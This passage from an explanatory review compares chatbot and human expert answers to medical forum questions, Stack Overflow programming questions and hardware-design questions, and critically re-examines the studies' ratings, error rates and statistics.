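| He and colleagues | Physicians on a paid Chinese consultation site | GPT-4 | Physicians chosen most often of three sources |
| Yan and colleagues | Edited book by bowel disease specialists | GPT-3.5 | No clear preference |
| *Human vs. artificial intelligence* | Hospital drug information service, checked by a senior physician | GPT-3.5 | All three raters preferred the physicians |

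The physicians did worst on Reddit and best where someone had paid for or checked their answers. Differences in the chatbots' abilities don't explain this pattern. GPT-3.5 easily beat the Reddit replies but only matched the book, and it clearly lost to the drug information service. GPT-4 answered both the German and the autism questions in August 2023. It beat the panel on the German questions but trailed the paid physicians on the autism questions.

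He et al. thought that physicians might work harder on paid consultations. The difference between Reddit volunteers and paid contractors in the WebGPT study is consistent with this. But the questions also became more specialized as the human answers improved, so the subject may explain some of the chatbots' difficulties. To separate the effects of payment and subject, researchers could ask the same doctors to answer similar questions once as volunteers and once for a fee, with time to check their work.

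## Newer models on r/AskDocs and the pooled medical evidence

Most of the chatbots in the medical studies so far ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When researchers gave newer models questions from r/AskDocs in 2025, doctors again rated the chatbots' answers far above the replies from the forum's physicians. Other recent studies looked at whether chatbots can recognize when a question shouldn't be answered as the patient asked it, a skill that such ratings can miss.

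### GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* is mainly about the rubric, but one of the rubric's four trial runs compared chatbot answers with physicians' answers on a forum. In August 2025, the researchers gave 50 questions from r/AskDocs to GPT-5, through ChatGPT, and to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The posts were 11 weeks old, so they are unlikely to have been in either model's training data. Four medical practitioners, all investigators on the study, scored the chatbots' answers and the most upvoted physician reply to each question.

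The rubric has ten domains: accuracy, safety, recognizing uncertainty, completeness, clarity, empathy, awareness of context, referencing, following instructions, and avoiding coerciveness, which includes flattery and attempts to keep the user engaged. For each domain, raters marked how much they agreed that the answer met the standard, using a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" with no neutral option. They could also mark a domain as not applicable.

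More than 90% of Gemini's ratings were favorable ("agree" or "strongly agree") in every domain except referencing. GPT-5 passed 90% in seven domains, but not in referencing, empathy or recognizing uncertainty. The physicians' replies received at least 45% unfavorable ratings in nine of the ten domains. Raters scored them significantly lower than the chatbots' answers in every domain except referencing, which they often considered not applicable.

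Each source had up to 200 ratings per domain, four for each question, and the significance tests treated them all as independent. As with the 2023 results, this overstates the precision, but the difference between 45% and 10% unfavorable would still be statistically significant even if the four raters always agreed. Each source would then have only 50 independent ratings, and the margin of error for the difference would be 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 50 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 50) = 0.16, or 16 points, less than half of the 35-point gap.

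### How the scoring rule treats a short reply

Before scoring, the raters imagined the answer an expert would give. They started each domain at "strongly disagree" and moved up a step only if the answer violated none of the criteria for the next step. The most serious fault in a domain therefore determined its score, however good the rest of the answer was.

This rule makes sense for catching dangerous advice, since nine sound paragraphs don't make up for one unsafe dose. But it may be much harsher on short answers. For example, someone might wake with a numb hand, fear a stroke and post a long description. A physician replies, "You slept on a nerve. Get seen today if it hasn't gone in an hour." The reply might be correct, but because it is so short, it could lose marks for empathy, completeness, uncertainty and referencing.

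The low scores in nine domains are therefore not evidence of nine separate failings. The OMNI researchers accept that their domains overlap. For example, asking for missing information counts toward both recognizing uncertainty and awareness of context. The rule also supports their warning against treating the forum replies as a benchmark, because a physician writing for the rubric would presumably have covered points that a volunteer on Reddit had no reason to include.

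The raters did not know which AI model had written an answer, but the chatbots' answers kept their original formatting and links, so the forum replies were probably easy to recognize.

Across the four trial runs, two raters gave exactly the same response only 30.8% to 53.4% of the time, and the Reddit run falls somewhere in that range. Agreement rose to between 59.3% and 79.6% when the researchers combined the two favorable options and the two unfavorable ones. Raters often agreed on whether an answer was good but not on how good it was. The combined figures matter more here because the main results use the same two categories, but even in the run with the best combined agreement, two raters differed about one time in five. Raters may have disagreed partly because they found it hard to imagine an expert answer. Eight of the 15 raters in the four runs said they were only "somewhat confident"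 about forming one.

The raters' written comments are less flattering to the chatbots than the scores. In the Reddit run, the most common complaints were:

- factual errors (40 comments)
- irrelevant or overly verbose material (35)
- missing references (33)
- failure to ask for clarification (22)
- failure to acknowledge the person's emotions (19)

These totals cover all the answers, so some of the comments may be about the physicians' replies, although the complaints about verbosity were probably mostly about the chatbots. The four raters made 600 assessments (150 answers each), so even the most common complaint applied to at most 7% of assessments, which is compatible with the high scores. But a chatbot can score above 90% for accuracy and still make factual errors that a doctor notices.

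### Asking before answering

Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, noticed that a doctor who needs more information may reply with a question. They studied 100 exchanges from iCliniq, a website where people pay to ask verified physicians questions. They drew ten questions at random from each of ten specialties and gave them to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without special instructions, in May 2025.

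The physicians often began with a series of questions, as they would when taking a patient's history. The chatbots tended to list possible explanations from most to least likely. They sometimes asked clarifying questions too, but rarely instead of giving an answer. Burns and colleagues did not count how often either happened. Physicians may ask questions first less often on Reddit, where Ruben and colleagues set aside only 12 of 195 physician replies because they asked for more information. A physician on a paid site can expect the patient to reply, while a volunteer on a forum may never hear from the person again.

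The researchers kept only the first reply, even when a conversation followed. A physician's opening questions therefore counted as the whole answer, which may partly explain why the physicians wrote less and expressed fewer emotions.

| | Physicians | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in words | 194 | 477 | 889 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade level | 9.2 | 9.9 | 11.3 |
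| Flesch Reading Ease (higher is easier) | 51.9 | 45.8 | 39.9 |
| Answers with compassion as the second most common tone | 57 | 80 | 51 |
| Answers with fear as the second most common tone | 10 | 11 | 33 |
| Answers with hope as the second most common tone | 17 | 5 | 10 |

The chatbots' text was harder to read than the physicians' by both formulas. ChatGPT's text was less than one school grade harder, but it also had more than twice as many words. All three sources exceeded the eighth-grade limit that the US National Institutes of Health recommends for patient materials.

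Two coders assigned an emotion, or none, to each sentence. Neutral sentences were the most common kind in almost every answer, so the study compared the second most common kind. Burns and colleagues found no significant difference in compassion, which is surprising because compassion ranked second in 80 of ChatGPT's answers and 57 of the physicians'. But their analysis left out 13 questions where the physician's reply contained no emotional sentences. Those replies were the least compassionate in the sample, so leaving them out probably hid part of the difference.

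The researchers also thought the chatbots showed a different kind of compassion from the physicians. A typical physician wrote "I understand your concern", while a chatbot might name the person's frustration and say it was understandable. However, the researchers removed greetings such as "Hello, Welcome back" from the physicians' replies before coding, which may have made the replies seem a little colder.

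### Questions with a false premise

Some questions rest on a mistake, and a direct answer could make things worse. In *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) studied how physicians on r/AskDocs handle such questions. They used GPT-5 to search 33,090 exchanges from 2013 to 2022 for cases where the physician had effectively answered a different question from the one asked, and found 1,103. Some of the patients had assumed a diagnosis or failed to see that their symptoms were urgent. Others had asked for a prediction that nobody could make from the post, and physicians often asked them for more information.

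The researchers then gave 100 of these questions to five models and measured whether each model corrected a false assumption and whether it answered the original question anyway.

| | Corrected a false assumption | Still answered the original question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 72% | 80% |
| MedGemma-27b | 71% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% |

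At least 61 of GPT-5's 100 answers did both, since 88 + 73 − 100 = 61. In an example the researchers wrote to resemble real posts, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin asks how to get a splinter out of her red, injured toe. She needs to see a doctor promptly, because foot infections can quickly become serious in people with diabetes. GPT-5 told her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, then explained how to take it out.

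The length of chatbot answers can make a correction easy to miss, a problem that a completeness score would not reveal. Physicians reviewed ten answers in which GPT-5 had corrected a false assumption, and in three of them the correction took up 5% of the text or less. When the researchers told the models exactly which assumptions were false, GPT-5 still answered the original question in 60% of cases and Claude in 33%, so recognizing the mistake was not the only difficulty.

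These figures don't show that physicians handle such questions better in general. Sambara and colleagues selected the exchanges because a physician had redirected the question, so the physicians succeed by design. The study didn't measure how often physicians miss a false premise, or how often a model corrects a patient who was right. GPT-5 also judged the answers, including its own. However, its verdicts matched those of two physicians 93% of the time in a check, and using Claude as the judge made no major difference.

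*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) also treats physicians' replies as the standard. It contains 948 questions and answers from 238 real consultations in which the patient wrote more than once. A language model compared each chatbot answer with the verified physician's and marked it correct, partially correct or wrong. GPT-5 did best of five models, with 41.2% of its answers correct, 47.5% partially correct and 11.3% wrong. The older GPT-4o had only 18.6% correct but almost the same share wrong, 11.7%.

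GPT-5 got 41% of answers right in *ThReadMed-QA* but more than 90% favorable ratings for accuracy in the OMNI study, which judged accuracy differently. The OMNI raters judged the physician's reply and the chatbot's by the same criteria, so they could find either one wrong. *ThReadMed-QA* uses the physician's reply as the answer key, and those replies average 62 words against GPT-5's 386. A chatbot can lose marks for suggesting a different but reasonable cause, and a physician's mistake counts against any chatbot that avoids it. Using a brief forum reply as the answer key probably underrates chatbots, although scoring such a reply for completeness underrates physicians.

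### What the meta-analyses pooled

In the meta-analysis *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026) found ten relevant studies published by March 2025 and combined the empathy ratings from four into one estimate. Because the studies used different scales, the researchers converted each result into a standardized mean difference, the gap between average scores measured in standard deviations. The pooled difference was 1.02 in the chatbots' favor (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60). Two other studies counted empathetic replies, and in these the pooled odds of an empathetic reply were 5.5 times as high for AI.

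An earlier meta-analysis by Howcroft and colleagues pooled 13 studies and got 0.87 (0.54 to 1.20). With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen chatbot answer would seem more empathetic than a randomly chosen human one about 73% of the time. The two reviews are not independent, because six of the ten studies in Richter and colleagues' review are also in the earlier one.

The 1.02 may itself be unreliable. Richter and colleagues report that it rises to about 1.25 without the bowel disease study by Yan and colleagues. For the other three studies, Howcroft and colleagues calculated differences of 1.44, 0.80 and 0.15, which average 0.80. A weighted average would reach 1.25 only if the study with 1.44 had at least 70% of the weight, yet that study was the least precise of the three. The 0.15 comes from a study of people with multiple sclerosis, in which ChatGPT led by 1.38 points on a scale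 from 10 to 50. If Richter and colleagues entered 1.38 as if already standardized, the average of the three would be 1.21, close to their result. This may explain the result, but other errors could produce a similar figure. They also write that physicians "slightly edged out" ChatGPT for accuracy in the autism study, but the scores they quote favor ChatGPT, 3.73 to 3.66.

### How much rests on forum replies

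None of the four studies in Richter and colleagues' forest plot, the chart of the results they pooled, used Reddit, although a passage in their methods lists the 2023 r/AskDocs study among them. That study does supply one of the two results behind the odds ratio of 5.5. Forum questions matter more in the earlier review, which gives a separate figure for each study:

| Source of the questions | Standardized differences in empathy | Simple average |
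|---|---|---|
| Reddit (3 studies) | 0.97, 1.44, 1.91 | 1.44 |
| Other public websites (2 studies) | 0.80, 1.44 | 1.12 |
| Patients' messages and clinic visits (8 studies) | −0.99, 0.15, 0.23, 0.48, 0.79, 0.83, 1.42, 2.08 | 0.62 |

The chatbots' average lead on Reddit was more than twice as large as in the eight studies that did not use public websites. The largest Reddit result, 1.91, is from the 2023 study. Clinicians replied to their own patients with access to their records in only two of the 13 pooled studies. The chatbots led by 0.48 in one, and the physicians led by 0.99 in the other, which was on dermatology. This fits the idea that forum replies make physicians look less empathetic than they are with their own patients. However, the studies also differed in their subjects, models and raters, and the largest lead, 2.08, came from replies to patients' complaints at a hospital, not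 from a forum.

Both reviews found far more variation between studies than chance would produce. The usual measure is I², the share of the variation in results that reflects real differences between studies. It was 73% for Richter and colleagues and 97% for Howcroft and colleagues. With that much variation, the average is a poor guide to any one setting. A prediction interval shows how poor, by estimating where the result of a new study would probably fall. For the nine GPT-4 studies in the earlier review, the pooled difference was 1.03, its standard error about 0.16 and the variance between studies 0.19:

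1.03 ± 2.36 × √(0.19 + 0.16²) = −0.07 to 2.13

A new study of GPT-4 could therefore find almost anything from no advantage to an enormous one.

The underlying studies also have weaknesses that pooling can't remove. Howcroft and colleagues used ROBINS-I, a standard tool for judging bias in studies without random assignment, and rated nine of their 15 studies at moderate risk and six at serious risk. Only one of the 15 used an established empathy questionnaire. Richter and colleagues considered their ten studies too varied for a single tool and judged the overall quality to be moderate. They noted that several studies had treated repeated ratings as independent. Neither review covers the models that scored so well on the OMNI rubric, since both searches ended before GPT-5 came out.

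In *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, a commentary on the newer review, Mishuris, Murray and Pandita (2026) accept that the chatbots' answers seem more empathetic. But they argue that empathy in a clinic also depends on timing and on responding as the patient reveals more, which a blinded rating of one written answer can't capture. They are more worried by Armbruster and colleagues' finding that patients gave high ratings to answers that specialists had flagged as potentially harmful. Health systems already use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, and Mishuris and colleagues warn that a doctor's review is little protection if the doctor lacks the time or knowledge to catch such errors. They call for trials that measure patients' understanding, trust and safety as well as empathy.

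## Stack Overflow answers checked for errors

Most raters in the medical studies judged accuracy from their own knowledge. Answers about programming are easier to check, because a rater can run the code or look up a function in its documentation. In the most detailed check of this kind at the time, Kabir and colleagues examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions sentence by sentence and recorded every fault. The questions came from a March 2023 copy of the site, and the answers came from a version of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-3.5, so the error rates are out of date. But researchers still have to decide what counts as an error and what to compare the errors with.

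### What the coders looked for

Two of the researchers wrote a codebook and revised it until their agreement on 20 new answers reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.83. They then divided the remaining answers, so most of the 517 were each coded by only one person. The labeling took about 216 hours.

An answer counted as incorrect if it contained any of four kinds of error:

- a conceptual error, where ChatGPT misunderstood the question
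- a factual error, such as an invented link or a false claim about what a function does
- a code error, where the code did not work or did not produce the desired result
- a terminology error, where ChatGPT used a technical term wrongly

To find these errors, the coders compared each answer with the accepted one and consulted documentation, tutorials and blog posts. They also recorded whether each answer was comprehensive, concise and consistent with the accepted one.

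| Questions | Correct | Consistent with the accepted answer | Comprehensive | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 517 | 48% | 22% | 65% | 23% |
| Most viewed | 55% | 21% | 64% | 16% |
| Average views | 46% | 22% | 64% | 26% |
| Least viewed | 42% | 25% | 66% | 28% |
| Debugging | 45% | 17% | 63% | 40% |
| How-to | 47% | 21% | 67% | 13% |
| Conceptual | 48% | 28% | 64% | 16% |
| Posted before ChatGPT's release | 53% | 22% | 68% | 17% |
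| Posted after | 42% | 22% | 61% | 29% |

Kabir and colleagues noted that the 52% of answers with incorrect information ranged from those with only a few faulty lines to those that were mostly wrong. One misused term was enough for an answer to count as incorrect. Conceptual errors were the most common kind, appearing in 54% of the incorrect answers, or about 28% of all answers. Code errors appeared in 28% of the incorrect answers. Only 2% of the code errors were syntax errors (mistakes in the grammar of a programming language), which a computer usually reports at once. Most were faulty logic or the wrong use of a function or library, which can be much harder to notice.

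One of the published examples is a beginner's C++ program that stores numbers in a list with ten positions. The program was supposed to quit if the user chose a position outside the list, but it crashed. Before storing a number, it checked whether the position was at least 0 *or* less than 10, which is true of every number, so it tried to write outside the list. The accepted answer explained this and changed "or" to "and". ChatGPT changed the check that made the program quit, so that it would quit only if the position was both below 0 and at least 10, which ChatGPT's own answer said was impossible. With this change, the program could still crash and would never quit as intended.

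At least 17% of the answers were comprehensive but contained errors, since 65% were comprehensive and 52% contained errors (65 + 52 − 100 = 17).

The coders found redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material in 77% of ChatGPT's answers. The paper's introduction describes these answers as more verbose than the human ones, but the coders checked only ChatGPT's answers for conciseness. ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), about 25% more than the human average of 214.

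In a published example of verbosity, someone asked which of three ways to check whether a JavaScript variable exists was best. The human answer named one and showed it in a few lines of code. ChatGPT described all three and said the choice depended on the situation. It also said that the simplest check, `if (elem)`, succeeds when the variable is zero or empty. The check actually fails in those cases, and ChatGPT's claim contradicted its own explanation two sentences earlier. A reader could easily miss such a mistake in a tidy overview.

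### Different from the accepted answer, but not wrong

The coders marked 78% of the answers as inconsistent with the accepted answer. An inconsistent answer is not necessarily wrong, since a different solution may also work. Offering a different number of solutions was enough to make an answer inconsistent, and 42% of the inconsistent answers did so.

In the published totals, 48% of ChatGPT's answers were correct and 78% were inconsistent with the accepted answer, so at least 26% were both (48 + 78 − 100). More than half of the correct answers differed from the accepted one in some way. Answers to debugging questions were inconsistent most often, at 83%, and almost half of the correct ones reached the same result through different logic or a different library. Marking every difference from the accepted answer as an error would have greatly understated ChatGPT's accuracy.

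### The missing error rate for human answers

Kabir and colleagues did not check the human answers for errors. They used the accepted answers as a reference, so there is no human error rate to compare with the 52%. An accepted answer can also be wrong, or can become wrong when software changes. *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow* (2018) examined 100 answers with outdated code and found that 99 were still marked as accepted. This shows that askers rarely unmark outdated answers, but not how common such answers are.

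Using accepted answers as the reference could also have affected ChatGPT's score. If the accepted answer contained a mistake, a coder might have blamed ChatGPT for contradicting it or missed the same mistake in ChatGPT's answer. Checking other sources would have prevented some of these errors. For a fair comparison, coders would need to apply the same codebook to the human and ChatGPT answers without knowing who wrote them, and judge both against documentation and working code.

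A smaller study, *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI for Software Q&A?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), used the same criteria for human and chatbot answers. The researchers gave seven programmers 40 questions from 2022 about Python and Java, each with its accepted answer and one from GPT-3.5. They assigned two programmers to each question, but the programmers skipped about a sixth of the assignments because they did not know enough about the subject.

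| Programmers' judgement | Human answers | GPT-3.5 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly understands the question | 95% | 80% |
| Fully addresses the question | 84% | 52% |
| Contains a factual error | 2% | 27% |

This is better evidence that GPT-3.5 made more errors than people did, but the human rate is very imprecise, because 2% of fewer than 70 completed assignments is only one or two assignments. The researchers also used only questions with more than five upvotes and an accepted answer, and such questions may well have attracted better replies than most. The programmers could identify the AI's answer for 86% of the questions, so their opinions of ChatGPT might have influenced their ratings.

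The 27% is about half of Kabir and colleagues' 52%, although both studies used GPT-3.5. The programmers looked for factual errors in a whole answer, while Kabir's coders checked each answer sentence by sentence and also counted misunderstandings, faulty code and misused terms. The questions differed too. The two rates therefore measure different things, and the gap between them is not evidence that either is wrong.

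### Questions posted before and after ChatGPT's release

ChatGPT answered 53% of the older questions correctly but only 42% of the newer ones. With 266 older and 251 newer questions, the margin of error for the difference is:

1.96 × √(0.53 × 0.47 / 266 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 251) = 0.086, or 8.6 percentage points

The true gap could therefore be from about 2 to 20 points. Kabir and colleagues thought ChatGPT did better when its training data contained more about a subject. Its higher score on the most viewed questions fits this explanation, since people write more about popular subjects.

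ChatGPT's release date is a poor dividing line for testing whether having seen a thread in training helped. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, but GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so the "older" group could include questions from the 14 months in between, which the model had not seen either. If having seen a thread did help, dividing the questions at September 2021 might have produced a larger gap. But the newer questions may also have been harder. *Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues, 2026) divided questions at the training cutoff, and two models from 2024 also did worse on the later ones.

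### Twelve programmers and eight questions

Kabir and colleagues also tested whether programmers would notice the errors. The 12 participants, 11 students and one professional software engineer, had three to eight years of programming experience. For each question, they saw a human answer and a ChatGPT answer in the same format and in random order, rated both, and said which they preferred. They could run the code and search the web, but could not look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Each participant had 20 minutes and rated about five pairs of answers, for a total of 56 pairs.

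| Average rating out of 5 | Human answers | ChatGPT answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.41 | 3.21 |
| Conciseness | 4.16 | 3.69 |
| Usefulness | 4.21 | 3.42 |
| Comprehensiveness | 3.89 | 3.98 |

Three of the four differences were statistically significant, but the difference in comprehensiveness was not. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time and failed to recognize its incorrect answers 39% of the time.

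Both percentages depend on the eight questions the researchers used, which they drew at random from the 517. ChatGPT had answered five of them incorrectly and three correctly. Suppose the human answers were all correct, and a programmer rejected every wrong answer and chose at random when both answers were right. This programmer would prefer ChatGPT's answer in about 19% of cases (3/8 × 50%), or in half of cases if all eight ChatGPT answers had been correct. The 35% is therefore higher than one would expect from people who noticed every error and cared only about correctness, but it isn't a general measure of how much programmers like ChatGPT's answers.

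The paper also reports that 77% of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred were incorrect. However, five of the eight answers were incorrect, so the figure would have been about 63% if correctness had made no difference to anyone's choice and participants had rated all eight questions equally often. The remaining difference could easily come from one or two persuasive wrong answers, or from some questions getting more ratings than others.

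The 39% figure is less sensitive to the mix of right and wrong answers because it covers only the wrong ones. But there were only five wrong answers, so replacing one obvious mistake with a subtle one could have changed the rate considerably. The exact figure, 39.34%, can't be a simple share of the ratings, because no fraction with a denominator of 56 or less rounds to it. The researchers probably averaged the participants' individual rates, which would give someone who rated two wrong answers as much weight as someone who rated five.

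Errors were in some ways easier to catch in the study than at work, because participants knew they were supposed to judge correctness and had a second answer for comparison. But they had only about four minutes per question, and they often missed errors that required running code or reading long documentation to find.

When the researchers asked about these missed errors, seven of the 12 participants mentioned ChatGPT's logical explanations and its complete, readable solutions. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between knowing a topic and catching the errors, but with so few participants they could have missed one. Four participants liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured language, and one said, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". Two others preferred the more casual human style. Participants correctly identified ChatGPT's answer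 about 81% of the time, even though both answers had the same format.

### Tone and length

Kabir and colleagues ran automatic text analysis on another 2,000 pairs of answers to compare their style. ChatGPT used about 10% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", and 54% fewer informal ones. They also noticed that human answers more often warned of a solution's side effects, while ChatGPT's used assurances such as "will certainly fix it". Such confidence may make an incorrect answer more convincing, though the researchers didn't test the effect of any particular wording.

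Their sentiment analysis is less reliable. It classified 85% of ChatGPT's answers and 73% of the human answers as positive. *LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions* (Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh, 2025) used a different program and classified 96% of the human answers in its sample as neutral. Both samples came from Stack Overflow, so the difference probably comes more from the programs than from the people who wrote the answers.

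Unlike the chatbots in most of the medical studies, the models did not consistently write more than people. In Xu, Nguyen and colleagues' larger collection of 624 questions, human answers averaged nearly twice as many words as GPT-3.5's. But GPT-3.5's answer was longer for 235 of the 442 Python questions, so a minority of very long human answers must have raised the average.

### Two larger studies

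Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *An exploratory analysis of Community-based Question-Answering Platforms*, collected 2,564 questions about Python and JavaScript from 2022. They call their model ChatGPT, but it was text-davinci-003, an earlier related model without the chat interface. Its answers were about 66% shorter than the accepted ones, although the comparison excluded answers of fewer than 20 words.

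The researchers checked only 200 answers for correctness, 100 for each language. They judged 75 of the Python answers and 71 of the JavaScript answers correct. The model gave no usable answer to five of the Python questions and 18 of the JavaScript questions, which the researchers counted as incorrect. Of the questions it answered, the model got 79% right for Python (75 of 95) and 87% right for JavaScript (71 of 82). It scored higher on Python overall only because it answered more of the Python questions.

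These rates are much higher than the 48% for ChatGPT in Kabir and colleagues' study, but the standard was more lenient. An answer passed if it proposed the same solution as the accepted answer or another upvoted one, if its code produced the desired result, or if documentation supported it. A working solution with a false sentence in its explanation could pass this test but would fail Kabir and colleagues'. The lenient standard may matter more to someone who only wants to fix a program, and the stricter one to a student trying to understand the code.

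Da Silva and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-2-7b, a small model from Meta that people can run on their own computers. They gave both models 768 questions, half from the five months before ChatGPT's release and half from the five months after. They used software that represents each text's meaning as a list of numbers to measure how close each model's answer was to the accepted one, but they did not count errors. On a scale where 1 is the closest possible match, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.64 and LLaMA 0.62, a small but statistically significant difference.

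The researchers call this a measure of reliability, but their own examples show how badly it can fail:

- Someone asked how to find the keys in a Java collection that had no value attached. LLaMA's code returned the empty values instead of the keys, so it didn't work, but the answer scored 0.89.
- Someone asked how to export a PDF form with boxes that could be filled in. The accepted answer explained that the software couldn't do this. ChatGPT correctly said the same, but it also suggested alternatives and scored only 0.10.

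A wrong answer can use nearly the same words and code as a right one, and extra advice can make a right answer look unlike the reference. Da Silva and colleagues recognized that low scores were unreliable and asked the two models to judge similarity of meaning instead. The two models' judgments hardly agreed (Krippendorff's alpha 0.02), and ChatGPT's agreement with a researcher's ratings was worse than chance (−0.21). Answers unlike the accepted ones were most often to questions about software frameworks and libraries, but the study can't show how often either model was wrong.

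ChatGPT's average similarity was almost the same for questions posted before and after its release. All the questions came from July 2022 or later, after its training data ended, so this result does not contradict the drop that Kabir and colleagues found.

### Students who had to write the code

*Which is a better programming assistant?* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 44 students completed programming tasks, 23 with ChatGPT and 21 with Stack Overflow. The researchers formed groups with similar programming ability and scored the students' code out of 100.

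| Task | ChatGPT group | Stack Overflow group |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 38.7 | 5.0 |
| Using a library | 56.2 | 27.4 |
| Debugging | 65.9 | 84.2 |

ChatGPT helped most when students needed new code, partly because Stack Overflow had few posts about those exact tasks. Stack Overflow worked better for debugging, where students could search for a specific error message and follow links to explanations. The groups were small, and only six students in total worked on one of the two debugging tasks.

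This experiment comes closer to measuring helpfulness than a comparison of ratings does, because the students had to produce something that worked. However, it compares ways of getting help rather than individual answers. The ChatGPT group could ask about their own task and follow up, while the other group relied on answers written for other people. Kabir and colleagues judged only ChatGPT's first reply, so they could not tell how often a follow-up question would have fixed a mistake.

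### What newer models change

These error rates come from 2023 models, so they don't show how often current chatbots are wrong. GPT-4 was already better than the free version, GPT-3.5. Kabir and colleagues gave GPT-4 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had answered incorrectly, and it got six right. It missed the other 15, or 71%, but that isn't its overall error rate because the test left out every question that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly.

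Models have improved considerably since then. *CodeEval* (2026) tested 15 models on 602 Python problems by running the code they wrote. The best model, GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, solved 90.5%. The problems were set exercises with clear tests, unlike many Stack Overflow posts, where the asker may not know which part of the program is at fault.

*Between the Commits* (2026) follows the development of a software project whose code was written entirely by AI, which is closer to everyday programming. Claude's statements were accurate 94.3% of the time when it reported or verified a fact, 89.3% when it diagnosed the cause of a problem, and 79.4% when it proposed a change to the design. About one response in four or five contained at least one inaccuracy. The nearest equivalent is the 52% for GPT-3.5, which also counted an answer as incorrect if it had a single error, but the tasks were too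 different to measure the improvement exactly. The AI also wrote tests that caught its coding errors before they became part of the project, a safeguard that the single replies in the 2023 comparisons did not have. *When LLMs Over-Answer* compares 2026 models more directly with accepted answers.

Programmers are still not good at noticing the errors that better models make. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are statements in a program about what should be true when it runs. Plain-language explanations did not improve their judgements overall. Poor explanations lowered the odds of a correct judgement by about 42% and made the programmers more confident. This is stronger evidence than the interviews with Kabir's 12 participants, because Kaufman and Murali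 varied the explanations and measured the effect.

Many programmers also don't check the code closely. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Another 45% said they read it but expected to miss subtle errors. All but one respondent said they had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who read more carefully reported this less often (correlation −0.53), though these reports rely on memory and may not reflect how many bugs people let through.

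## Hardware-design questions answered by 2026 models

Kabir and colleagues checked only ChatGPT's answers for unnecessary material. In *When LLMs Over-Answer*, published in July 2026, engineers judged both the human answers and those of four much newer models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.5. The questions were about hardware description languages, which engineers use to describe digital circuits in text. Software turns that text into a physical circuit, so a mistake in an answer may not show up until late in the design process.

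### The questions and the engineers

The researchers searched a June 2025 copy of Stack Overflow and found 6,246 hardware questions with an accepted answer. About 53% were about Verilog or its extension SystemVerilog, and 43% were about VHDL, the other main language. DeepSeek-V4 sorted the questions into four types: debugging (3,139), conceptual (2,009), generation of new code (630), and optimization (468).

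The researchers drew 363 questions in the same proportions and gave each one to a single model, chosen at random. The model saw the original title and text, with no instructions about length or style. The margin of error is about 5 percentage points for the full sample. Differences between models or question types are much less certain, because each model answered roughly 91 questions and the sample included only about 37 generation questions and 27 optimization questions.

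Nineteen engineers with one to three years of experience judged the answers to about 19 questions each. They marked an answer as redundant if the part that directly answers the question contained anything repeated, overlapping or off-topic. They marked it as verbose if it included unnecessary background, summaries or digressions. They also chose which answer was better to read.

| | Human answers | Model answers |
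|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 4.4% | 65.7% |
| Verbose | 5.8% | 69.1% |
| Preferred for readability (6.6% were ties) | 35.1% | 58.3% |

The share of verbose answers is not far below the 77% that Kabir and colleagues found for ChatGPT in 2023, although the two studies used different criteria.

The engineers considered at least 27% of the models' answers verbose but still preferred them for readability (69.1 + 58.3 − 100). The models' lead in readability, 23 points with a margin of error of about 10, is much smaller than the gaps in redundancy and verbosity. Nobody asked the engineers which answer they would rather use, so their overall preference is unknown.

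### One fix or several

The paper uses a Verilog debugging question as an example. The human expert gives one targeted fix, while the model offers several possible answers and then adds background and a summary that the asker does not need. The researchers call this combination over-answering.

In an invented example, an engineer wants a value to move through two registers, one per clock tick, but in simulation it passes through both in a single tick. The code uses `=`, which makes Verilog carry out the two assignments in order, so the second register picks up the value the first has just received. An expert might tell the engineer to use `<=`, which updates both registers together. A chatbot might give the same fix, then suggest swapping the two lines or putting them in separate blocks, and reprint the whole program. Swapping the lines would also fix the symptom, but the fault would return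 if someone later changed the order. Separate blocks that still used `=` could behave differently depending on which block the simulator ran first.

The researchers describe redundancy mainly as a surplus of alternative solutions, but an answer that gave one solution and then repeated it would also count, so the share of answers that offered several solutions may be lower than 65.7%. Redundancy was worst for generation and debugging questions and milder for conceptual ones.

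The choice of questions may also make alternatives look less useful than they are. A list of possibilities might be most useful when a post leaves out something important, and the sample probably includes fewer such posts because every question had an accepted answer.

### Labeled answers and single raters

The two answers appeared in random order, but the questionnaire identified which was the accepted answer and which was the model's. An engineer who expects chatbots to ramble may be quicker to mark the model's answer as verbose, and any engineer can infer from the word "accepted" that the other answer worked for someone.

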